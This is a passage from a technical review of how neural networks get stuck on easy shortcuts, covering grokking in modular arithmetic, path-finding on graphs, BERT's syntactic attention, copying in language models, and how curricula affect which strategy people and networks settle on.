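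In another of Frydenlund's experiments, the network had to list the first and last node of every arm in pairs before answering. It learned which nodes were first and which were last, but usually not which first node went with which last node, and only four of 80 runs solved the task. The hard part is therefore retracing an arm, even when the network doesn't have to choose between arms.

### Later results

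Researchers still find that ordinary training fails on this task. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) reports chance-level accuracy on graphs of several sizes, though the networks still fit the training data by memorizing the first node and copying the rest.

In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) found that a transformer trained to predict only the first node can succeed if the arms are short enough. Their transformer, with 1.6 million parameters, learned most graphs whose arms had three nodes after the centre, but none with four. A larger network did not get past this limit. This fits the earlier failures, because the shortest arms that Bachmann and Nagarajan tested had four nodes after the centre.

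Large language models did only slightly better. Without writing out intermediate steps, GPT-4o and the open-weight model Qwen3-32B learned the task on arms of up to five nodes after the centre. Models trained directly on arms of six, seven or eight nodes stayed at chance. Models trained on five nodes did better than chance on arms of up to eight without further training, so they could carry out the search at lengths where direct training had not led them to discover it. Models that learned to write out the backward search solved arms of 20 nodes after only 20 training updates.

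Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, changed the training targets instead. On graphs with two arms of five nodes, ordinary training stayed at 50% accuracy for every amount of data they tried. A network also trained to predict one node further ahead reached 100% with 500,000 training examples, although it still wrote its answers one node at a time.

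They then added branches at every node on the path, so that copying no longer identified the next node. Ordinary training now improved with more data and larger networks, though predicting several nodes ahead still worked better in most settings. The improvement is consistent with copying having harmed learning, but branching also creates easier decisions near the goal, which would explain the improvement on Frydenlund's account. Outside graph tasks, the gain from predicting further ahead varied widely. Predicting seven tokens ahead raised accuracy from 10% to 87% on a logic puzzle, but only from 60% to 65% on an arithmetic one.

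Huang and colleagues also give a reason for the failure that does not involve copying. They analysed a simplified two-layer transformer on a graph with two arms of three nodes each. The model solves the task when its first layer fetches the goal from the question and its second layer finds the goal in the edge list. At the start of training, the second layer weights all positions equally, so the gradient from predicting the first node pushes the first layer's attention away from the goal and towards the edge list, where the answer appears. Predicting one node further ahead corrects this, because that node is the goal and its loss trains the first layer directly. The result may not carry over to full transformers, which Bachmann and Nagarajan expected to learn arms this short easily.

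### What kind of block this is

Too little capacity can't explain the failure on the smaller graphs, because the same networks learn the reversed paths. Too little data can't explain it either, since the small transformers were still at chance after training on 100 million fresh graphs. The networks fail because ordinary training lacks an intermediate target that is harder than copying one edge and easier than retracing a whole arm. The later nodes could serve as such targets, but they lose their value for this purpose once the network can predict them by copying.

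Giving more weight to the examples or tokens that the easy rule gets wrong should help against gradient starvation, but it is unlikely to help here. The loss on the first node stays at about $\ln d$, or 0.69 with two arms, until the network starts memorizing, so the error is already large. Training on the first node alone, which puts all the weight on it, also failed. The error reflects the wrong choice of arm but provides almost no information about which step of the search to change.

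## Grokking and loss plateaus: does memorization cause the delay?

A network can also fit its training data by memorizing the answers. This easy partial solution is right on every training example but usually wrong on new ones. On some tasks, networks memorize first and generalize only after thousands more training steps. This late generalization is called grokking, and researchers disagree about whether memorization causes the delay.

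Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) first described the effect in *Grokking*. They trained small transformers on part of a table, such as the results of dividing one number by another modulo 97, and tested them on the missing entries. A network trained on half of the division table fitted its training data in under 1,000 steps. It showed almost no sign of generalizing until step 100,000, and its test accuracy came close to 100% only near step 1,000,000. The delay between fitting the training data and generalizing was shorter with larger training sets.

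### How a network adds on a circle

Most later studies use modular addition, where the answer is the remainder when $a+b$ is divided by a prime $p$. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs for $p = 113$, then worked out from its weights how it adds.

The network represents each number $a$ by the angle $2\pi ka/113$, for a few whole numbers $k$ called frequencies. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles, and because a full turn leads back to the start, the remainder comes out automatically. The score of a candidate answer $c$ is approximately a weighted sum of

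$$\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k\,(a+b-c)}{113}\right)$$

over the frequencies, which were 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 in the main network. For 100 + 50 the right answer is 37. All five cosines equal 1 there, so with equal weights the score is 5. For the neighbouring answer 38, four of the cosines are negative and the score is about −2. When Nanda and colleagues deleted everything except these frequencies from the network's outputs, the test loss fell by 70%. Deleting any of the five made it much worse.

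### Progress during the wait

Because Nanda and colleagues knew the algorithm, they could look for it earlier in training. The network memorized the training pairs in the first 1,400 epochs (passes through the training set, here one update each). From epoch 1,400 to 9,400, the training and test losses barely changed. But removing the five frequencies increasingly hurt the network's answers to the training pairs, so it was already switching to the Fourier-based algorithm on examples it had memorized. Between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, the memorized solution faded and test accuracy jumped. The Fourier-based algorithm therefore started to form soon after memorization, long before test accuracy jumped.

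Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023), in *A Tale of Two Circuits*, found a similar shift in networks that learned the parity of three bits out of 40. At first, most of the 1,000 hidden neurons contributed to the predictions. Around the jump in test accuracy, the weights of six to eight neurons grew rapidly while the others' weights shrank, and this small group came to determine the predictions.

The early solution need not be pure memorization, though. On modular addition, Merrill and colleagues saw above-chance test accuracy before grokking, at the level expected if a network that had memorized the answer to $a+b$ also gave it for $b+a$.

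### Circuit efficiency

Why would a network with 100% training accuracy change its method at all? Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, gave an explanation based on weight decay. Training with weight decay minimizes

$$L = L_{\text{cross-entropy}} + \frac{\alpha}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2,$$

where $\lVert\theta\rVert$ is the weight norm, the overall size of the weights. The argument has four steps:

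1. Once every training answer is right, the network can still lower the cross-entropy by making its logits larger, which makes it more confident. Larger logits usually need larger weights, which weight decay penalizes.
2. Suppose the network contains two circuits, one that memorizes and one that adds. The more efficient circuit is the one that produces the same logits with a smaller weight norm.
3. If the adding circuit is more efficient, shifting some of the work to it keeps the logits the same and reduces the penalty. The total loss can therefore still fall, even though no training answer is wrong.
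4. A memorizing circuit has to store every additional example, so its cost grows with the training set. An adding circuit already gets new examples right, so its cost stays the same. Above some critical training-set size, adding is cheaper.

Varma and colleagues tested the last step by training some networks on random labels, which the networks could only memorize. As the training set grew, these networks needed a larger weight norm to produce the same logits, while networks that had learned to add did not.

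The theory also predicts that a network can lose its ability to generalize. When Varma and colleagues took a network that had generalized and continued training it on a small enough part of the table, its test accuracy fell to near zero. As predicted, the size at which this happened did not depend on the strength of weight decay. Near the critical size, at least six of 200 runs settled at intermediate test accuracy.

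The theory is incomplete, because networks can grok without weight decay, as in the million-step example from Power and colleagues. Varma and colleagues suggest that gradient descent itself may also favour efficient circuits.

Circuit efficiency explains why the network eventually switches, but not why the adding circuit develops slowly. In a simulation with two competing circuits, Varma and colleagues saw delayed generalization only when the adding circuit learned more slowly. When both learned at the same speed, the test loss fell together with the training loss. They list why the adding circuit develops slowly as an open question.

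### Two readings of the delay

The starvation reading is that memorization causes the delay by leaving too little training error to drive the learning of the better algorithm, so further progress depends on weight decay. The formation reading is that the right internal structure takes time to develop, and that memorization finishes earlier because it is faster but doesn't cause the delay.

Studies of grokking usually measure the gap between when a network fits the training set and when it generalizes. This gap can close because the network generalizes sooner or because it memorizes later, and only the first would show that memorization had delayed generalization. The total time to generalization is therefore the better measure for this question.

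The simplest way to make memorization harder is to enlarge the training set. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) used only 20% of the table because networks trained on larger shares generalize without the characteristic delay. Nanda and colleagues also found that the gap between training and test loss disappeared with enough data, but both losses still dropped sharply only after a number of epochs. The network took time to find the algorithm even when it did not memorize first. But more data also provides more evidence for the algorithm, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of memorization.

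In *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023) did the opposite. They made memorization easier by adding input dimensions that contained spurious information, and this induced grokking. The result fits the starvation explanation, but the extra inputs could also have made the right structure harder to find.

### Restricting activations and attention

In *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking*, Yildirim (2026) changed the network instead of the data, forcing the activations (the lists of numbers passed between layers) to have length 1 so that the network could use only their direction. Yildirim also rescaled the output weights, which limits how confident the network can become. The table compares these networks, trained without weight decay, with standard ones that use layer normalization. Layer normalization also rescales activations, but its learned factors let their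 size vary. Each entry is an average over all ten runs or over only the successful ones.

| Task | Standard network | Activations of length 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Addition, low learning rate | 54,160 epochs | 2,480 epochs |
| Addition, high learning rate | 7,800 epochs | 820 epochs |
| Multiplication | 28,220 epochs | 2,200 epochs |
| Combining permutations of five items | 39,900 epochs (8 of 10 runs) | No run succeeded in 100,000 epochs |

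On addition and multiplication, training and test accuracy rose together, and the networks still learned the Fourier-based algorithm. Total time to generalization fell by a factor of about ten to twenty, so the gap did not close merely because memorization slowed down.

Yildirim removed the delay on addition in a second way, by making the attention layer give equal weight to every input position. This suits addition because the order of the numbers doesn't matter. All ten standard networks with this change reached 100% test accuracy, again without a long delay.

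The addition results alone fit both explanations. Limiting confidence keeps some error on every training example, which should reduce starvation, but fixed-length activations also suit an algorithm that represents numbers as angles. On the permutation task, however, the restricted networks had the same limit on confidence and fitted the training data perfectly, but never generalized. So the restriction does not prevent memorization, and limiting confidence is not enough to produce generalization. The speed-up on addition probably depended on the match between the restriction and the algorithm.

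Singh, Misra and Orvieto (2026), in *Explaining Grokking in Transformers through the Lens of Inductive Bias*, found more direct evidence of a memorizing shortcut. They periodically recomputed the training loss after rescaling the inputs to the feed-forward block to length 1. While the network was memorizing, the rescaling raised the loss a lot, so the memorized answers depended on the size of those inputs. This dependence weakened as the network generalized.

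They then varied where the network applied layer normalization, with five runs for each setting:

- Normalizing the inputs to the feed-forward block, which removes the size information, led to the fastest generalization.
- Normalizing all the inputs to the attention layer helped only slightly.
- Normalizing only the inputs that determine the attention weights prevented generalization within 10,000 epochs. It made attention concentrate on fewer positions, whereas addition requires information from both numbers.

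How quickly a network fitted the training data did not predict how quickly it generalized. An easy way to memorize may therefore slow generalization, consistent with the starvation reading, but generalizing also requires the network to keep what the target algorithm needs.

### Injecting the right structure or the wrong one

If the delay is the time that structure takes to form, supplying the structure should shorten it. Howe (2026), in *Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay*, tested this on addition modulo 97. An extra loss term pulled together the network's internal representations of examples in the same group and pushed the others apart. The groups were one of three kinds:

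- **True structure:** pairs with the same sum modulo 97.
- **Related structure:** pairs with the same difference modulo 97, which requires the same angles but combines them differently.
- **Random structure:** arbitrary groups of the same sizes, which the network can only memorize.

Time ratios in the table compare each run with an ordinary run from the same starting weights, so values below 1 mean faster generalization.

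| Added structure | Runs that generalized within 50,000 epochs | Median time ratio | Fastest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 of 10 | 1 | 5,500 epochs |
| True, weak | 8 of 10 | 1.17 | 5,100 epochs |
| True, medium | 6 of 10 | 1.22 | 2,850 epochs |
| True, strong | 8 of 10 | 0.80 | 2,000 epochs |
| Related, all strengths | 14 of 15 | 1.25 | 12,950 epochs |
| Random, all strengths | 0 of 20 | At least 2.2 | None |

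Only the true structure sped up generalization, and the median improved only at full strength. The best run was 2.75 times as fast as its ordinary counterpart, but eight of the 30 runs with true structure did not generalize within the budget. The related structure did not harm generalization.

The networks with random structure failed even though they still had plenty of error to learn from. Their confidence on the training examples stayed at about 60% to 70%, the same as with the true structure. Under the starvation reading, we would expect some of them to generalize. However, the random groups forced the network to keep memorizing, rather than just leaving memorization available. The experiment therefore shows that incompatible structure can block the target within the budget, but it doesn't show that ordinary memorization does.

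The extra loss also made the weights two to three times larger overall. Howe reproduced this growth in 15 ordinary runs, and none of them generalized. Their confidence exceeded 99% and their logits grew to around 10,000, which is consistent with saturation having stopped learning. Starvation can therefore be severe when the weights are large.

Holding the weight norm low while injecting the true structure made all ten runs generalize, at a median of 8.6 times the ordinary speed. This comparison does not include runs with the low norm alone, so it does not show how much of the gain came from the structure.

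### Weight norm and rank

Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, varied the weight norm without adding any structure. They first measured the norm at which networks normally generalize, then held other networks at a multiple $\rho$ of that value throughout training. The time to generalization followed

$$T \propto e^{7.5\rho},$$

so each additional 10% of the usual norm roughly doubled the time. Across the range tested, the norm changed the time about 19-fold, compared with about twofold for the learning rate. Networks generalized at norms above and below the usual value, so a high norm caused a delay that could look like a block if training stopped too soon.

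This supports the idea that starvation plays a part, because larger weights usually mean larger logits and less remaining error. But generalization does not always depend on the total norm. In *When Data Falls Short*, Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025) trained networks on addition modulo 107 to imitate the output probabilities of a network that had already learned addition modulo 113. These networks generalized from 20% of the table, where ordinary training failed, even though they had no weight decay and their weight norm increased. Imitation may have helped by conveying structure or by providing targets that keep the error from vanishing, and the experiment does not distinguish the two.

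Another possibility is that networks generalize because their weights become simpler. The rank of a weight matrix is the number of independent directions it uses, and it falls around the time of grokking. Mehendale and Chopra (2026), in *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, measured when the rank fell in 29 transformers that grokked. All of them memorized the training set within 250 steps, but they reached 95% test accuracy between step 6,500 and step 21,000. The rank fell fastest about 900 steps after a network reached that accuracy. Memorization took about the same time in every run, so its timing cannot explain the threefold variation in when the networks generalized.

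Mehendale and Chopra then limited the rank of a weight matrix from the start by writing it as the product of two smaller matrices. Using a product changes training even without a rank limit, so they compared these networks with full-rank networks that had the same product form.

- Limiting the feed-forward input weights to 32 directions gave an average of 14,350 steps, compared with 14,100 for the control. With a limit of 16, the average was 16,417 steps and only three of five runs succeeded.
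- Limiting the embedding, which turns each number into its initial list of activations, prevented 15 of 20 runs from generalizing.

The final solution needs only about 13 directions in the feed-forward input weights and eight in the embedding. Networks may need more directions to find a solution than to represent it afterward. In this case, compactness therefore results from generalization and does not make it happen sooner.

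### Plateaus without memorization

Long delays also occur when memorization is practically impossible. Gopalani and Hu's pair-sum network saw new examples at every step, and its loss still plateaued.

On other tasks, networks also learned part of the solution during the plateau, such as the final carry when adding numbers of up to four digits. The rest of the output was often repetitive. In the pair-sum task, around 80% of neighbouring outputs were identical within about 50 steps. The internal representations of different output positions became almost parallel, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.95.

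The slow learning of attention that prolonged the plateau also caused these symptoms. Attention to the correct positions grew while the loss was still flat. Strengthening this attention from the start reduced the repetition and lowered the similarity to a brief peak of about 0.6, while weakening it prolonged both symptoms. If the plateau occurs because the attention pattern is slow to form, it should disappear when the network starts with the finished pattern, and it did.

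Gopalani and Hu found a similar repetitive stage in language models. They had early checkpoints of the open Pythia models generate eight tokens in response to each of 100 questions. In models with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the similarity of the representations rose from between 0.4 and 0.65 to above 0.9 within a few training steps. Many answers repeated one token, such as a line break. In the open model OLMo-2 7B, the similarity was about 0.93 at step 150 and 0.43 at step 600. Gopalani and Hu intervened on attention only in the small networks, so they did not establish whether the repetition delays learning in language models.

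### Which reading fits, and where it applies

The evidence favours the formation reading as the main explanation for the delay. Plateaus occur without memorization, limiting confidence did not help on permutations, and in Howe's comparison only structure that matched the task made generalization faster. Starvation is still a plausible contributor, since large weights greatly lengthen the delay and the size of activations gives networks an easy way to memorize. A more direct test would limit confidence on modular addition without restricting the activations or adding structure, for example with spectral decoupling's penalty on logits. If the networks then generalized much sooner, starvation would account for more of the delay than the present results suggest.

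But modular addition is an unusual task, and the permutation results show that a remedy that works for it can fail on another small table. Whether a delay occurs at all also depends on the set-up. In *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* (2026), three networks that learned the parity of three bits out of 20 reached 99% training and test accuracy within 100 steps. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) also found no grokking on such parities, though Merrill and colleagues did. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) describes a race between memorization and generalization whose outcome depends on model size. For addition modulo 193, 197 and 199, no model size tested produced a delay in every one of the ten runs.

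Grokking also occurs outside arithmetic. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) induced it on images, language and molecules. Varma and colleagues attribute those delays to very large starting weights, and expect a different cause in arithmetic. They also note that their explanation of grokking relies on a gap between an inefficient solution that is learned quickly and an efficient one that is learned slowly, with nothing in between. Realistic tasks involve many partial skills that differ in learning speed and efficiency.

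Memorization differs from the shortcuts in earlier sections mainly in how much weight norm it takes. Memorizing a large table takes more norm than adding, so weight decay pushes the network towards the target algorithm. A simple shortcut may take less norm than the target, and weight decay would then push the network towards the shortcut. In the simulation by Varma and colleagues, a generalizing circuit that was less efficient than the competing circuit never grew. A lower-norm shortcut might also explain why most of Chou and Hoang's successful two-layer networks fell back to the shortcut under stronger weight decay, although nobody has measured how much norm the two rules take in that task.

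## Experiments that suppress an early strategy or change the order of training

Most of the removal experiments so far made the easy solution useless throughout training. Researchers can also suppress a strategy for part of training and then allow it again, or present the same kinds of data in a different order. These experiments test for path dependence, where the final solution depends on what the network learned earlier and in what order. They can also reveal a critical period, a stretch of early training when a network must learn something or it will never learn it well.

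### Suppressing attention to grammar in BERT

BERT is a language model that learns by filling in hidden words. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) trained a 12-layer version on Wikipedia and books. They studied syntactic attention structure, in which attention heads specialize in a word's grammatical neighbours. For example, if "nests" is hidden in "The bird builds ugly nests", one head may attend to its adjective, "ugly", and another to its verb, "builds".

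This structure appeared abruptly between steps 20,000 and 30,000, as the loss dropped steeply. Soon afterwards the models improved on BLiMP, a test of 67,000 sentence pairs. In each pair, the model should give the grammatical sentence ("These patients do respect themselves") a higher probability than the ungrammatical one ("These patients do respect himself"). Random guessing would give a score of 0.50.

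The timing suggests that grammatical ability depends on the attention structure. But across 25 BERT models with different random seeds, the strength of the structure did not correlate with the BLiMP score. Chen and colleagues therefore intervened during training by adding a term to the loss:

$$L = L_{\text{words}} + \lambda \sum_{(i,j)} \gamma(i,j).$$

The sum runs over all pairs of grammatical neighbours, and $\gamma(i,j)$ is the largest attention weight any head places between words $i$ and $j$. A positive $\lambda$ suppresses the structure and a negative one promotes it. The table gives averages over three runs.

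| Attention structure | Loss at 100,000 steps | BLiMP at 100,000 steps | Loss at 300,000 steps | BLiMP at 300,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 0.74 | 1.55 | 0.75 |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.67 | 1.76 | 0.62 |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.75 | 1.55 | 0.76 |
| Promoted throughout | 2.39 | 0.74 | 2.17 | 0.77 |

Permanently suppressing the structure lowered the grammar score, and three times as much training did not restore it. Permanently promoting the structure left the grammar score intact but raised the loss a lot, so the structure seems to compete with something else the model needs.

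Briefly suppressing the early attention structure lowered the loss at 100,000 steps only slightly, from 1.77 to 1.75. That raises the typical probability of the right word from 17.0% to 17.4%. Chen and colleagues also chose to end suppression at 3,000 steps because, of several end points, it gave the best result on this same loss, and choosing that way tends to exaggerate the gain. The gain had vanished by 300,000 steps, so the early structure caused at most a small delay.

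A different strategy had much larger effects. When the structure was suppressed, the models' loss dropped at around step 6,000, earlier than in ordinary training. These models got better at predicting words from long stretches of text before short ones, and their attention depended less on distance. Chen and colleagues infer that the models were relying on related words anywhere in the passage instead of on local grammar.

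What happened when the suppression ended depended on whether this alternative strategy had already taken hold:

- When suppression ended well before step 6,000, the grammatical structure appeared sooner than usual and more strongly.
- When it ended during the transition to the alternative strategy, the models came out worst on every measure of quality.
- When it ended after the transition, the sudden rise in grammatical attention never came, though the models were not as bad as those released in the middle.

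Chen and colleagues found the same pattern when they gave every model 50,000 steps after its release, so a shortage of time doesn't explain it. Models released early enough learn the grammatical structure immediately, which makes this look like a critical period, although the researchers hesitate to use that term.

The alternative strategy therefore fits the definition of a block better than the grammatical structure does. It is quick to learn and lowers the loss, and the grammatical structure doesn't form normally once the alternative is in place. But grammatically related words are often adjacent, so the added term also discourages attention to nearby words in general. The especially poor results in the middle of the transition suggest that some of the damage comes from changing the loss at an unstable moment, whichever strategy the model is learning.

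### Removing the training signal for copying

Language models trained to predict the next token also change abruptly early in training, when they form induction heads and start to copy repeated text, and their loss drops sharply. Some researchers had suggested that this change enables in-context learning in general, which is the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested this on models with a billion parameters. They left a token out of the loss whenever it completed a pair of tokens that had already occurred in the same text, which excluded 31.7% of the tokens.

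The model without a signal for copying ended with 66% lower accuracy at repeating random sequences than an ordinary model. In a control model, removing an equal number of randomly chosen tokens had almost no such effect. At step 5,000, accuracy was 93.5% in the control model, 93.7% in the ordinary model and 13.3% in the model without a signal for copying.

Şahin and colleagues then gave the models 34 tasks that require more than copying, such as answering "Cairo" for Egypt after seeing Greece paired with Athens and China with Beijing. The model without the copying signal averaged 19.5%, and the ordinary model averaged 20.6%. When the examples in the prompt never contained the right answer, the model without the copying signal scored 22.1% and the ordinary model 15.1%. In that test, both models learned to do the tasks at about the same point in training.

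So the copying stage is probably not necessary for learning these abilities, and it doesn't noticeably delay their onset. It is less clear whether copying leaves a model worse at them. The ordinary model may have scored lower because it copied a wrong answer from the prompt, not because it had learned less about the task. The intervention also weakened copying without eliminating it, and the small amount that remained might be enough to support the later abilities.

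### Two strategies that share a layer

One strategy interfered with another in BERT, but in the image-labelling transformer of Singh and colleagues, two strategies competed and helped each other at the same time, which they call "coopetition". The network sees two labelled images and then labels a third, either by copying the label of the matching image or by recalling the label from training. Recall eventually replaces copying.

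The strategies differ in what the first layer does. For copying, first-layer heads attend to the previous position, so each label carries information about the image just before it, whereas for recall they attend to the current position, so each label carries information only about itself. In both cases, the second layer compares the third image with what the labels carry and copies the best match to the output. When Singh and colleagues replaced the second layer in earlier versions of the network with the one from the end of training, the network's behavior stayed almost the same at every point after the initial plateau. When they froze the first layer at some point in training, the network stopped moving from copying to recall.

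To test whether the shared layer helps, the researchers trained networks on sequences whose labels changed randomly from one sequence to the next, which made recall useless. These networks stayed on a plateau for a long time. Networks that started with a second layer taken from the end of an ordinary training run learned to copy quickly. But the network in that run had itself used copying earlier, so the layer might have kept something from that stage.

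A stricter version used a second layer that had never taken part in copying. Singh and colleagues trained a network on sequences that only recall could solve and saved checkpoints during training. They then froze the second layer and the output weights from one checkpoint and trained the rest of the network on sequences that only copying could solve.

| Training on recall before the layer was frozen | Did the network learn to copy? |
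|---|---|
| Less than 9.8 million sequences | No |
| 9.8 to 31.5 million sequences | Yes |
| More than 31.5 million sequences | No |

A half-developed recall strategy therefore provides a part that copying can use, but a mature one is too specialized. In another test, the recall networks continued training with nothing frozen on ordinary sequences, which either strategy can solve. Networks resumed from early checkpoints went through a temporary copying stage, but copying never appeared once recall had fully formed. Gradient starvation would explain this, because recall already gives the right answers on ordinary sequences.

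A small mathematical model reproduces the sequence of events. It has four vectors, which gradient descent adjusts towards target values marked with a star:

$$L = \left(\lVert a^*\otimes b^*\otimes c^* - a\otimes b\otimes c\rVert^2 + \mu\right)\lVert d^*\otimes b^*\otimes c^* - d\otimes b\otimes c\rVert^2 + \alpha\lVert a\otimes d\rVert^2.$$

$a$ stands for the first-layer part of copying, $d$ for the first-layer part of recall, and $b$ and $c$ for the parts they share. The symbol $\otimes$ multiplies every entry of one vector by every entry of the next, so a strategy works only if all three of its parts are right. The first bracket is the error of copying, and the next factor is the error of recall. Since the two are multiplied, either strategy can lower the loss by itself. Because of the constant $\mu$, copying always leaves some error, so only recall can bring the product to zero. The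 last term penalizes a network for keeping both $a$ and $d$.

In the simulation, $d$ has 160 entries and the other vectors have 20, which makes recall slower to learn. Copying develops first, with the help of $b$ and $c$. When $d$ catches up, the last term drives $a$ back to zero and copying disappears.

Under the model, copying should survive if $\mu$ is zero, meaning that copying works as well as recall in the end. In the original task, the matching image was a different drawing of the same character, which makes matching harder. Singh and colleagues replaced it with an exact copy of the third image, and copying then persisted in both the small network and a 12-layer one. An early strategy can therefore persist because no other strategy performs better on the training task.

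### Fading out a built-in aid

Designers sometimes build help into a network and remove it later. Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Training Trajectories Determine Circuit Removability in Annealable Soft-Prior Transformers*, studied the effect of removing such help at different times. Their two-layer transformers read pairs of keys and values and had to give the value that belonged to a certain key. The aid was a learned table of preferences for looking a certain distance back, which the network added to its attention scores:

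$$S_{ij} = \frac{Q_i\cdot K_j}{\sqrt{d}} + g\,B_{ij}.$$

The first term is ordinary attention from position $i$ to position $j$. $B_{ij}$ is the aid, and the gate $g$ scales it by a factor between 0 and 1. A network that had the aid throughout and learned the gate setting scored 77.2% with the aid. The table gives scores without the aid, averaged over five runs.

| The aid during training | Accuracy without the aid |
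|---|---|
| Never available | 9.1% |
| Always available | 9.5% |
| Always available, then 2,550 further steps without it | 17.8% |
| Cut off at step 600 | 9.7% |
| Cut off at step 1,050 | 29.3% |
| Faded out between steps 600 and 1,050 | 73.4% |

Networks that never had the aid did not learn the task, and networks that always had it could not do it without the aid. When the aid was gradually faded out, networks did nearly as well without it as others did with it. The aid therefore helped networks learn the task when it was gradually removed, but left them dependent on it when it was kept. The networks in the third row had as many steps without the aid as the faded ones, so the difference comes from the training path rather than the amount of practice.

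Yang and colleagues suggest that small changes in $g$ keep the network close to a working solution at each stage, while a sudden cut moves it to a region from which the gradient doesn't lead back. The attention heads that did the retrieval took over between about steps 1,200 and 1,500, after the aid was gone. But a sudden cut at step 1,050 did far worse than a fade that ended at the same step, so the intermediate stages must have prepared the network in some way.

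Fading out the aid gave only a small improvement on a task that required continuing a linear function from examples, where networks without the aid learned well from the start. The experiments used only tiny networks, with at most about 265,000 parameters.

### Changing how reliable a cue is

In the opposite case, a network starts training without a useful shortcut and is given one later. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, added textures to small photographs of ten kinds of object. In early training, the texture matched the object's class in a share r of the images. At r = 0.1 the texture was useless as a cue, because a random texture would also match one time in ten. They then continued training the networks on images in which the texture was a very reliable cue, and tested them on images whose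 texture belonged to the wrong class.

| Shortcut strength in early training | Accuracy before the second stage | After one pass through the new data | After 48 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0.1 | 30.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |
| r = 0.5 | 15.4% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| r = 0.75 | 8.8% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| r = 1 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Training first without a shortcut helped, but a single pass through data in which shortcuts were common removed most of the benefit. After 48 passes, every network chose the texture's class every time.

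The benefit lasted longer on an easier task with textured handwritten digits. After one pass through the shortcut-rich data, a small convolutional network still classified 63.3% of the conflicting images correctly if its early training had used r = 0.25, compared with 12.5% for r = 0.75. A small attention-based network scored 95.4% after early training at r = 0.25 and 48.0% at r = 1.

Park and colleagues also degraded the early images while leaving the texture fully predictive. This did not prevent the shortcut, so the shortcut depends on how well a cue predicts the label, not on how much detail the images contain. However, their test measures which cue a network follows, so a score of zero doesn't show that the network has lost the ability to recognize the objects.

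### Rules and exceptions in people and networks

A curriculum is a planned order of training examples, often from easy to hard. In *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks*, Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that starting with a simple rule made it easier for both people and networks to give that rule up later.

In the experiment, 207 people sorted drawings of bugs into "good" and "bad". There were eight different bugs, which varied in three features with two versions each. A rule about a single feature, such as the wings, was right for six bugs and wrong for the other two, the exceptions. Everyone saw 240 drawings with feedback, and a quarter of these showed exceptions. For one group, the share of exceptions rose from zero at the start to half at the end. A second group saw a quarter throughout, and a third saw the exceptions mainly at the start and none at the end.

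Rubruck and colleagues also trained one small network for each person on the same sequence of bugs. The table shows which solution people and networks followed in a test without feedback.

| Solution at the test | Simple to complex | No curriculum | Complex to simple |
|---|---|---|---|
| People: simple rule only | 22.2% | 30.2% | 56.9% |
| Networks: simple rule only | 19.4% | 39.7% | 58.3% |
| People: rule and exceptions | 65.3% | 44.4% | 19.4% |
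| Networks: rule and exceptions | 51.4% | 41.3% | 29.2% |

The remaining people and networks guessed, always gave the same answer, or followed a wrong rule. The match is close partly because Rubruck and colleagues chose the networks' learning rate and noise to fit average human accuracy.

Some of these differences could reflect what the learners had seen most recently. To check this, Rubruck and colleagues gave all the networks one more block of 48 bugs, a quarter of them exceptions. The networks trained in the simple-to-complex order were still 4 percentage points more accurate on exceptions than those with no curriculum. But the disadvantage of the complex-to-simple order disappeared, so the networks that had seen the exceptions early had only forgotten them temporarily.

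In the group with no curriculum, people often used the simple rule before the full solution. Of those using the simple rule in one block, 30.4% used the full solution in the next, compared with 11.5% of those doing anything else. This is consistent with the simple rule helping people find the full solution, but people who learn quickly may also reach both stages sooner. The experiment varied the order of training, but the simple rule was available to all three groups, so it doesn't test whether having an easy solution available affects learning.

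When a network learns the simple rule, its hidden neurons come to respond almost entirely to one feature. The other two features then have little effect on the hidden layer, and the gradients that could bring them back are weak. Gradually increasing the share of exceptions helps by strengthening those gradients. By the end, the networks trained in simple-to-complex order represented the two exceptions more distinctly.

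A second experiment tested this account. Before the main task, 1,027 people sorted a different set of bugs, using either a one-feature rule or a rule that combined two features. Those who used the one-feature rule should develop a stronger habit of ignoring the other features.

| Earlier task | Reached the full solution with no curriculum | Reached it with simple to complex |
|---|---|---|
| One-feature rule | 41.7% | 78.8% |
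| Two-feature rule | 51.4% | 73.4% |

Without a curriculum, people with the one-feature habit did worse, but the curriculum removed that disadvantage. Networks also gained more from the curriculum after the one-feature task. When Rubruck and colleagues froze the hidden layer, the curriculum still helped, but by the same amount after both tasks. So the networks' habit was stored in the hidden layer's representation of the bugs rather than in the weights that turn that representation into an answer.

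People can also stay with a workable strategy when a better one appears. In *Abrupt and Spontaneous Strategy Switches Emerge in Simple Regularised Neural Networks* (Löwe, Touzo and colleagues, 2024), 99 people learned which of two keys to press for dots moving in different directions. Partway through, the colour of the dots also began to predict the right key, but participants were not told. They had been right only about 60% of the time on the trials with the least visible motion, so using colour could greatly improve their accuracy. About half of them (49) switched to it abruptly, after 130 trials on average.

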